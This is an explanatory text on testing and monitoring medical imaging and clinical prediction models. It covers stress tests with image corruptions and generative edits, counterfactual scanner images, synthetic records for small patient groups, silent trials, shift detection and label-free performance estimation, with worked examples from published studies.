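The chest X-ray test specified above would measure how often a model fails at six hospitals, but it would provide little information about unusual conditions. If 1% of its 6,000 main X-rays were badly blurred, there would be 60 blurred X-rays, and only about 12 of them would be abnormal. The test would include no X-rays from a scanner that goes on sale next year.

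A stress test uses deliberately hard, rare or altered cases to find the conditions in which a model fails. It can't measure how often the model will fail in clinical use, because the developers choose how many hard cases to include. A stress test might show that a model misses 40% of abnormalities on blurred X-rays, but only a representative sample can show how common blur is.

### Blur, noise and contrast

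The simplest stress test alters images whose correct answers are already known. Developers run the model on the originals, change every image in the same way, and run the model again with the same threshold. They then repeat the test with stronger changes. The patients are the same each time, so differences between patients can't explain a drop in performance.

The changes are simple arithmetic. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and noise adds a random number to each pixel. A contrast change moves each pixel's brightness towards or away from the image's average. Gamma correction raises each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a chosen power. With a power of 1.7, black and white stay the same but a mid-grey of 0.5 darkens to 0.31.

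In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) applied five such changes at six strengths to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. AUROC mostly held steady, but sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold shifted, as they often do at real hospitals. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, were more stable than older types, but much of this advantage on X-rays disappeared without the usual first round of training on everyday photographs.

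Corruption tests can also show which faults matter most. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), a network that identified tissue types with 90.7% accuracy on clean images did much worse under motion blur, but stain changes did little harm. A larger network was more accurate on clean images but not consistently more robust. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark of seven corruptions at five strengths and links them to faults in taking or processing images, such as motion blur when a patient moves.

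A strong corruption can remove the evidence for the correct answer. If blur erases a hairline fracture, no reader could find it, so missing it isn't a flaw in the model. The test result is still useful for deciding how poor an image can be before it falls outside the intended use, a boundary that Homeyer and colleagues found hard to draw.

It is less clear whether corruption tests predict how a model will perform at a new hospital. The best-known evidence that they don't comes from everyday photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 models under 213 test conditions. It separated robustness from general accuracy, since a model that falls from 90% to 76% still scores higher on the new data than one that falls from 80% to 75%. After this adjustment, robustness to artificial changes was at most a weak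 guide to robustness on naturally different photographs. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than others.

Developers often blur and recolour training images, so a model can learn to handle blur without getting any better at handling images from a new scanner.

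### Removing the disease and keeping the shortcut

Image generators can make more specific changes. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used one in *RadEdit* to test whether a pneumothorax detector was really detecting chest tubes. They wanted X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung, and their real test set had only 16.

The researchers started with X-rays that showed both a collapsed lung and a tube. They marked the collapsed lung as the area to change and the tube as an area to keep, then prompted the generator for a normal chest. They had to mark the tube because generators learn shortcuts too. An earlier editing method removed the tube when it was prompted to remove only the collapsed lung. After software discarded poor edits, 628 images remained.

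The researchers also tested COVID-19 detectors. One was trained on images of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another, so it could classify an image by recognising which collection it came from. The researchers erased the signs of COVID-19 from the images but left their other features.

| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
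| COVID-19, trained with the shortcut | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, both groups from one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, tubes almost only in sick patients | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, trained to outline tubes and collapsed lungs | 93.7% | 81.7% |

None of the edited images shows the disease, so the last column is specificity, which isn't directly comparable with the accuracy beside it. Still, the first pneumothorax detector raised a false alarm on 82% of the edited images. Real X-rays of this kind make up about 1% of the collection, so the detector could fail on most of them and still have an accuracy of 93.3%.

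The second and fourth detectors are controls. If the editing had left marks that cause errors in any network, they should have failed too. The COVID-19 control did not fail, which is good evidence that the first detector used the shortcut. The pneumothorax control lost 12 points, and it is hard to tell how much of that came from a remaining shortcut and how much from imperfect editing.

### Generating the same patient on another scanner

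A counterfactual image shows how a patient's image might have looked if one thing, such as the scanner, had been different. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) checked how well tests on such images predict a model's performance on real ones.

Their generator is a causal model, which means that the researchers specified in advance what influences what. For chest X-rays, they assumed that the scanner and the patient's recorded sex each affect the image but not each other. The generator learned from images labelled with these two attributes, without any diagnoses. It then creates a counterfactual in three steps:

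1. It compresses the original image into a set of numbers meant to capture everything except the scanner and recorded sex, such as the shape of the ribs.
2. The researchers change the scanner, the sex or both, and leave those numbers alone.
3. It builds a new image from the numbers and the changed attribute.

The researchers trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, each on X-rays from one of two scanner manufacturers, and another 18, each on X-rays from one sex. They tested each classifier on counterfactual images, on images with five simple corruptions, and on real X-rays from the group left out of its training. They matched the real groups by age and pneumonia rate so that those differences couldn't explain the results. A further experiment tested breast density grading on mammograms.

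The main measure for X-rays was the change in average precision, which summarises positive predictive value across all thresholds. The table shows how closely the change in each stress test correlated with the real change. A correlation of 1 would mean the two changes rose and fell together perfectly, though they could still differ in size.

| What changed | Correlation, counterfactual images | Correlation, best simple corruption | Counterfactuals got the direction right |
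|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Both together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | Weaker | 96% |

Overall, the counterfactual images predicted changes in performance better than simple corruptions did. Unlike the corruptions, they also predicted that performance would improve when classifiers were moved to images from one of the two X-ray manufacturers.

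However, the correlation of 0.93 overstates how well the scanner test compared classifiers. The 18 classifiers form 153 pairs, and the counterfactual and real tests put about 114 of them in the same order (the published rank correlation is 0.49). If the nine classifiers facing one change of scanner all got worse and the nine facing the reverse change all improved, as the averages suggest, then predicting the direction correctly is enough to order 81 pairs. In the other 72 pairs, both classifiers faced the same change, and the test would have ordered only about 33 correctly, no better than chance. The test predicted whether a new scanner would help or hurt, but not which classifier would perform best after the change. The tests of recorded sex and of combined changes agreed better with the real rankings.

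The accuracy of the predicted drops also varied. For one X-ray manufacturer, the counterfactual test was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 for the best corruption. For the other, it was off by 0.032, about the same as plain blur at 0.031. On mammograms from one older scanner, the counterfactual test badly underestimated the drop. The corruptions might have done better at other strengths, since the researchers used one fixed strength for each.

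The main limitation is that the generator was trained on images from the target scanners, though not from the test patients. The method can therefore help a hospital that has many images from a new scanner but few matching diagnoses, but it can't show how a scanner will affect a model's performance before anyone has images from it. Changes to recorded sex are also harder to interpret than changes of scanner, because the generator may alter anything that differed between men and women in its training data.

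A related method doesn't need diagnoses for the test images either. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) generated 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages, and measured how often the classifier's decision changed. They also deliberately built biased classifiers, for instance by raising the scores of all female patients. An ordinary measure of error on the original images barely changed, from 0.444 with no added bias to 0.445 with a small bias and 0.443 with a medium one. The average error over the generated versions rose from 0.594 to 0.724 to 0.771.

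### Synthetic records for small groups

Health records can cover thousands of patients and still include very few from a particular group. If a model is right for 80% of patients in that group and the test set has only ten of them, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 13 percentage points.

van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, proposed filling the gap with synthetic patients. They train a generator on the whole real test set, ask it for many records from the small group, and run the model on those. They can repeat this with several generators to see how much the answer varies.

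No new patients enter the calculation, so it may seem odd that this could help. The generator borrows patterns from everyone else, for example how age and blood pressure go together. This works if the same patterns hold in the small group. If the synthetic records misstate the model's accuracy by *b*, they are a better guide than the real patients when

*b*² < *A*(1 − *A*)/*n*,

where *A* is the model's true accuracy in the group and *n* is the number of real patients. With an accuracy of 80%, synthetic records can be off by up to 12.6 points and still beat ten real patients. To beat 1,000 real patients, they would have to be within 1.3 points.

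The method worked well in several tests on medical and financial records. For groups defined by two features, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 with synthetic records and 20.3 with the real test set alone. In another test, the researchers used American prostate cancer records to predict how models would perform on British patients. Their estimates were off by about 2 points, compared with about 25 for the ordinary American test set. But they had selected patients in both countries so that half had died, which removed any difference in death rates. They also needed to know how several features, such as age and cancer stage, were distributed in Britain, because age alone wasn't enough.

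The appendix to *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* shows that the size of the error depends heavily on the generator. On a set of income records, the preferred generator was off by about 1 point for the two smallest racial groups but by almost 18 for a group with 9% of the records. Two other types of generator were off by 16 to 38 points across the groups. For groups with fewer than ten real records, the uncertainty ranges were 10 to 20 points wide, and the researchers advise collecting more data.

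In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) tested four kinds of generator on a simulated cohort of 50,000 adults with known true relationships. All four reproduced the overall distributions, but none also preserved the subgroups, the effects of risk factors and the links between variables. Risk models trained on records from the best-calibrated generator had an overall calibration slope only 0.048 away from the ideal of 1. Within five groups ranked by social disadvantage, the slope was off by 0.15 to 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for models trained on the original records. The study used synthetic records for training, so it is only indirect evidence about testing, but a generator that distorts small groups is a poor choice for measuring performance in them.

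### Can synthetic cases replace real ones?

Homeyer and colleagues say synthetic images should not replace real ones in test sets, because generators oversimplify how real images vary. Supporters of synthetic data reply that rare groups have too few real cases, and future shifts have none yet. Van Breugel and colleagues go furthest, asking whether the field should move from limited real test data towards synthetic data. Stammel and colleagues claim only that their synthetic images help with specific shifts the generator has learned.

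Homeyer and colleagues have the stronger case when the goal is to measure how often a model fails. A synthetic test set contains only the variation its generator can produce, which can be very little. In *Beyond Fidelity* (2026), Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, who work at the FDA but don't speak for it, compared real head CT scans with scans simulated from the physics of X-rays. The simulated scans all came from variations on one digital head and covered only a narrow part of the brightness range in real patients.

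Their objection is weaker for stress tests, which can be useful without matching clinical use in every respect. The edited X-rays exposed a shortcut that an ordinary test had missed. The counterfactual scanner images show that a simplified model of variation can be accurate enough to predict the direction of a change. Researchers can measure a generator's bias rather than assume that it is harmless or that it invalidates the test.

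The table lists evidence that would justify trusting a synthetic test for a particular shift.

| Check | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Compare predicted and real changes for several models under the same shift | Direction, size and ranking all agree | Only the direction agrees |
| Pass images through the generator without changing anything | Performance stays the same | Performance drops |
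| Test a model known to cope with the shift | It still does well | It fails too |
| Test a deliberately biased model | The test detects the bias | The bias goes unnoticed |
| Ask specialists to compare each original with its altered version | Only the intended feature changed | The disease or a chest tube disappeared as well |
| Compare the synthetic images with real, unlabelled ones from the target scanner or group | They vary about as much | They cluster in a small part of the real range |

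The first check is the most important, because the others can only rule out particular faults. Looking realistic is much weaker evidence, since a thousand realistic images could all show the same easy case. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists voting together distinguished real from generated chest X-rays with 96.7% accuracy, but a generated image that looks slightly wrong could still expose a model's reliance on a shortcut. Kahaki and colleagues doubt that one pass mark could suit every use, and are still studying how their quality scores relate to a model's performance.

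For the first check, a hospital could validate the generator on pneumonia, where it has many confirmed cases, and then use it for a rarer disease on the same scanner. It could test the model directly on its real pneumonia cases, but it may have too few cases of the rarer disease to do that. Using the generator this way assumes that the scanner affects the appearance of both diseases in similar ways, which is plausible for a change in contrast but less so for fine detail.

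A few real cases can also confirm a large failure. Sixteen X-rays with a tube and no pneumothorax are too few to measure a false-alarm rate precisely. But if the rate is 82%, the detector would wrongly flag about 13 of them, while a detector with a 10% rate would flag one or two. A developer who finds a problem this large in a synthetic test should look for real examples before dismissing the result or publishing 82% as the clinical false-alarm rate.

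## Checking performance at each site and over time

The chest X-ray test specified earlier would measure performance at six hospitals in one year. The result could be wrong for a seventh hospital, and could become wrong for the original six as they replace machines and change their practices. At one service, the vendor had just set a local threshold for Mia, but its recall rate roughly tripled after a software update to the mammography machines.

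Suppose a model's sensitivity averages 85% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between them. If a company measured sensitivity perfectly at one hospital, the next hospital would typically differ by about 7 points (5 × √2). With perfect measurements at six hospitals, the seventh would still typically be 5.4 points from their average. Testing at more hospitals shows how much performance varies, but a new hospital still can't tell from those results whether the model will perform poorly there.

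According to *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, almost 80% of the intensive care studies with external validation used data from the same US hospital, in a version of the MIMIC dataset.

Models can also become less accurate gradually. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate. Another study used 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland and found that models predicting death in hospital remained effective for over a year, then slowly declined. An old test set can't reveal this decline, because an unchanged model gets the same score on it every year.

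### Recurring local validation

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose replacing one-off external validation with "recurring local validation". Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it, then repeat the test regularly. Software companies already monitor and update their models in a similar way.

They argue that researchers usually choose external datasets for convenience, while companies sell one model to many different hospitals. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients and care differ so much between those places.

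An obvious objection to checking performance at each site is the money and work it takes. In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) found that every hospital needed its own connections to its network and image archive, and graphics processors with at least 48 GB of memory. They found this daily work harder than the modelling.

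Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure sensitivity precisely. At 1% prevalence, measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points takes about 13,900 consecutive cases. A hospital that takes 40 X-rays a day would need almost a year to collect them, and experts would have to label them all. Repeating the test every year would require labelling nearly every X-ray the hospital took.

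Youssef and colleagues consider whether a hospital without enough data could rely on a test from a similar hospital. They say nobody has a validated way to measure similarity, and two hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines. They recommend a pilot phase even when a test from a similar hospital is available, and say small amounts of local data can be useful.

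A small local test can at least expose a severe failure. Mayo needed only ten known strokes to find that a commercial program didn't work on its scans. Small hospitals could also pool labelled cases with others that use the same machines and software, although a pooled average could hide a failure at one hospital.

Youssef and colleagues are right that hospitals need local tests, but go too far in suggesting that external validation may be unnecessary. A hospital choosing among five products can't run a long trial of each, and external results can help it reject the worst ones. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes the more moderate position that local tests may be enough for a model that one institution builds for itself, but that external validation becomes particularly important if others will use it.

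### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on new patients as they arrive and records its outputs, but doesn't show them to the staff treating those patients. This tests the model under real conditions without putting patients at risk from its mistakes.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. The researchers set its threshold on separate data, aiming for 90% sensitivity.

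| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after correcting the image files | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised its AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, its AUROC rose to 0.85.

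The researchers had used the first trial's patients to find that correction, so they added those patients to the training data and ran a second silent trial on new patients. The second trial's AUROC of 0.91 is therefore better evidence than the 0.85.

Silent trials can also reveal missing inputs. *DEPLOYR* describes 12 models that predicted laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several points lower in live use than on past records. This may be partly because some data in the records were not yet available when the models made live predictions.

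The length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how long it takes to appear. Suppose a model predicts death within 30 days, 5% of patients die in that time, and 40 new patients arrive each day. Enrolling 139 patients who will die would take about 70 days, and following up the last patients enrolled would take another 30.

The hospital also has to check the model's answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies published from 2015 to 2025. Most of the studies reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what clinicians found in practice.

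### From a local threshold to routine use

A hospital can use its past cases to choose a threshold, then check it in a silent trial. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, did this at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. Their model, EAGLE, predicts from lung cancer slides whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. The centre normally runs a rapid laboratory test on every sample, but could skip it when EAGLE's score was very low or very high.

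The researchers chose three pairs of thresholds using 374 earlier samples, then ran EAGLE silently on 197 new ones from May to August 2024. AUROC was 0.896 on the earlier samples and 0.890 on the new ones. The least cautious thresholds would have avoided 43% of rapid tests in both groups, while the most cautious would have avoided 25% in the earlier group but only 18% in the new one. The trial shows that the thresholds worked on later patients, but the centre had also supplied EAGLE's training data, so it doesn't show whether they would work at another hospital.

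After a silent trial, a hospital can let some of its staff use the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care (2025)* describes how Penda Health in Kenya randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to its AI system. For the others, it ran in the background without showing alerts. In real use, slow systems often kept the feedback from arriving in time, a problem that earlier testing had missed.

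Kadoury and colleagues describe a model that uses X-ray videos of the heart's arteries to estimate how well the heart pumps. The model was tested silently, then its results were shown to clinicians, and then it entered monitored use. In 207 patients at two Canadian hospitals, it detected reduced pumping with an AUROC of 0.84. Between June 6 and July 22, 2026, the software at one of these hospitals, the Montreal Heart Institute, sent 607 jobs to this model and two others. Of those jobs, 92 failed because the files didn't contain the kind of video the models needed.

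Clinicians there also rated the models' reports, and 78.1% of the 638 ratings were positive. That percentage isn't an estimate of accuracy, because clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports and were more likely to review cases that the system had flagged or where they disagreed with it.

Random sampling avoids that bias. Each month, experts could check a random 100 flagged and 100 unflagged X-rays, and the hospital could weight the results by the total number of X-rays in each group. One or two missed cases among the unflagged X-rays could change the estimated sensitivity a lot, so the hospital should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions about small changes.

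### Detecting a shift without labels

Hospitals can look for changes in a model's inputs or outputs before they have any labels. A two-sample test checks whether the cases from two periods differ by more than chance would explain.

One common method turns each image into a list of features, φ, and measures the distance between the average features of the two periods:

MMD² = ‖average of φ(*x*) in period 1 − average of φ(*x*) in period 2‖².

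Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two groups of images. With suitable features, it can detect a change in how much the images vary as well as a change in their average. To judge whether the distance is unusually large, the software mixes all the images, divides them at random into two new groups and measures the distance again. If it does this 999 times and *b* of the random divisions give a distance at least as large as the original, the *P* value is (1 + *b*)/1,000. Nine such divisions would give a *P* value of 0.01.

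In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of test on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay. When the researchers gradually increased the share of men, it detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images per group, but with 500 it never came close to detecting the change. A large radiology provider might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, while a small one might take months.

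Comparing two periods can also miss slow changes. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small differences over time. Suppose a model normally flags 10% of X-rays, and the hospital ignores the first percentage point above that each month. If the rate rises to 12%, each month adds one point to the total. An alarm set at five points would go off in the fifth month, even if no single month looked unusual.

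### Telling prevalence shift from acquisition shift

Detecting a shift doesn't identify its cause. More disease among patients and a new scanner can both raise a model's scores, but they need different corrections. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for telling these causes apart without new labels.

The method compares the model's outputs and also compares features from a separate network trained without diagnoses. Outputs were better for detecting prevalence shifts, and features for detecting changes in the images. With 250 mammography exams, outputs detected only 25% of scanner changes, while features from trained networks detected at least 80%.

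If the method detects a shift, it then works through these steps:

1. It estimates how common the disease is among the new cases from the model's outputs.
2. It resamples the old cases to give them the same prevalence.
3. It compares the features again. If the difference has disappeared, the method attributes the shift to prevalence alone.
4. If a difference remains, the images have changed too. The method then compares the outputs before and after the resampling to decide whether prevalence also changed.

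The researchers tested it on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina.

| Type of shift | New images | Correctly identified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Acquisition | 500 (250 exams for mammography) | 89% |
| Prevalence together with a change in scanner, site or sex | 1,000 | 85% |

These results are promising, but the researchers created the shifts by resampling existing datasets, so real changes may be messier. The method also classifies both a new scanner and a new mix of men and women as covariate shift, so a hospital would have to check its equipment and patient records to find out which had changed.

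### Shifts without harm and harm without shifts

During the first wave of COVID-19, the average AUROC of the Canadian X-ray model barely changed, even though the test detected a shift. A change in the input matters only if it affects the output or changes what the output should be. Suppose a model's score is 2*z*₁ + 0*z*₂. If a new scanner changes *z*₂ from 1 to 10, a test on the features may detect the change, but the score stays the same.

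In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) changed only features that the final layer did not use in two chest X-ray classifiers. A test on the features raised an alarm in all six experiments, while a test on the outputs raised none. When they altered the X-rays themselves, for example by adding blur or noise, the feature test detected 97% of the changes and the output test detected 52%.

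Output-based signals were better at predicting the loss of accuracy in the probabilities, but a feature-based signal was best at predicting the loss of AUROC, so a hospital has reason to monitor both kinds of signal. Neither classifier had reached the minimum quality the researchers set in advance, so the exact percentages may not apply to better models.

Conversely, a model can become less accurate while its inputs look the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before vaccines were available to predict deaths from COVID-19. It would badly overestimate the risk of death after widespread vaccination. If the X-rays still looked similar, a test for changes in the images or scores could miss the problem.

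### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled cases. The simplest method averages the model's confidence in its chosen diagnoses. If the model gives its diagnoses for four cases probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85% and 70%, the estimated accuracy is 85%. Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers first adjust the model's confidence to match its accuracy on labelled cases from the original hospital.

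*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, October 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that makes this adjustment separately for each predicted class. A model can be overconfident about common diseases and underconfident about rare ones, and a single adjustment can't correct both. The final version of MOVAL averages the results of three estimation methods.

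The researchers tested MOVAL on two sets of everyday pictures and on images of skin lesions, where the model was trained on one collection and tested on seven others. They also tested it on models that outline the heart, the prostate and brain lesions on MRI scans. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| What the tool estimated | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, pictures and skin lesions | 4.9 | 3.1 |
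| AUROC, pictures and skin lesions | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Sensitivity, pictures and skin lesions | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Positive predictive value, pictures and skin lesions | 27.3 | 24.1 |
| Overlap with the correct outline, heart | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Overlap with the correct outline, prostate and brain | 16.1 | 7.7 |

The estimates for accuracy and heart outlines were fairly close, but an average error of nearly 16 points for sensitivity is too large for most medical decisions. An error of that size could make a model that misses a quarter of cases appear to miss only a tenth. Also, two of the three tasks behind the first four rows were not medical.

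No method can reliably estimate a model's accuracy from only its inputs and scores without assuming something about the shift. Suppose that in January a model assigns an 80% probability of pneumonia to each of 100 X-rays, and 80 of the patients have it. In June it assigns the same probability to 100 X-rays that look the same, but only 40 of the patients have pneumonia because another disease that causes similar patches has become common. Accuracy has fallen from 80% to 40%, but a method that uses only the X-rays and scores must give the same estimate in both months.

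Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for acquisition shifts, in which the patients and the meaning of the labels stay about the same. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking a small labelled sample.

### False alarms and missed declines

Dolin and colleagues argue for monitoring with known error rates instead of depending on clinicians to notice problems. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

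They propose testing separately for a change in the data and for a decline in performance. If *M*₀ is the model's original performance, *M*₁ its current performance and τ the largest acceptable decline, the second test asks whether

*M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ.

Doctors should choose τ on medical grounds, because with enough cases even a trivial decline becomes statistically significant.

Repeating a test creates more chances for a false alarm. If a hospital tests one measure every week with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the weekly results are independent, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing changes. With 20 measures, it should expect about 52 false alarms a year.

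The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With one test a week for a year, each *P* value would have to be below about 0.00096 to raise an alarm. A test with 999 random divisions can't give a *P* value below 0.001, so the hospital would need more divisions. A stricter threshold also makes real changes harder to detect, so Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods that control false alarms as data arrive.

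A test with few labelled cases can easily miss a serious decline. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90%, and the hospital checks 50 sick patients each quarter. If the hospital raises an alarm whenever the model misses ten or more of them, the chance of a false alarm is about 2.5% per quarter. But if sensitivity falls to 80%, the hospital has only about a 56% chance of noticing in any one quarter.

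Retraining can help when a decline is real. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that, in a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, updating a model after detected shifts improved its performance during the pandemic. Guan and colleagues warn that an update can also make a model worse at recognising rare conditions or groups it previously handled well, so the hospital needs to retest it on new cases.

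### When clinicians act on the alerts

Once clinicians start using a model, its alerts can change the outcomes the hospital later uses to evaluate it. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 50 of those patients and 10 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 50 cases.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After doctors acted |
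|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorated | 50 | 20 |
| Other patients who deteriorated | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 20% |

The model appears to have worsened because its alerts helped patients. If developers retrained it on these records, it could learn to classify such patients as low risk and stop flagging them, even though they were safe only because doctors had treated them.

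Alerts can also make a model seem better than it is if they lead staff to look harder for disease, as may have happened with the delirium model at Mount Sinai Morningside. A radiologist who sees the model's answer may be more likely to agree with it, and the radiologist's report may then become the label.

For images, a hospital can avoid much of this problem by asking experts to label a random sample without seeing the model's output. This doesn't work for outcomes that treatment can prevent, because nobody can tell from the records what would have happened without the alert.

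Researchers can estimate the effect of alerts by hiding some at random. At Penda, the system recorded the alerts that clinicians without access would have seen, so researchers could compare similar visits with and without visible alerts. Clinicians in the same clinic may still influence one another, and patients in the comparison group lose any benefit the alerts provide. Withholding alerts is easier to justify while doctors don't yet know whether the alerts help.
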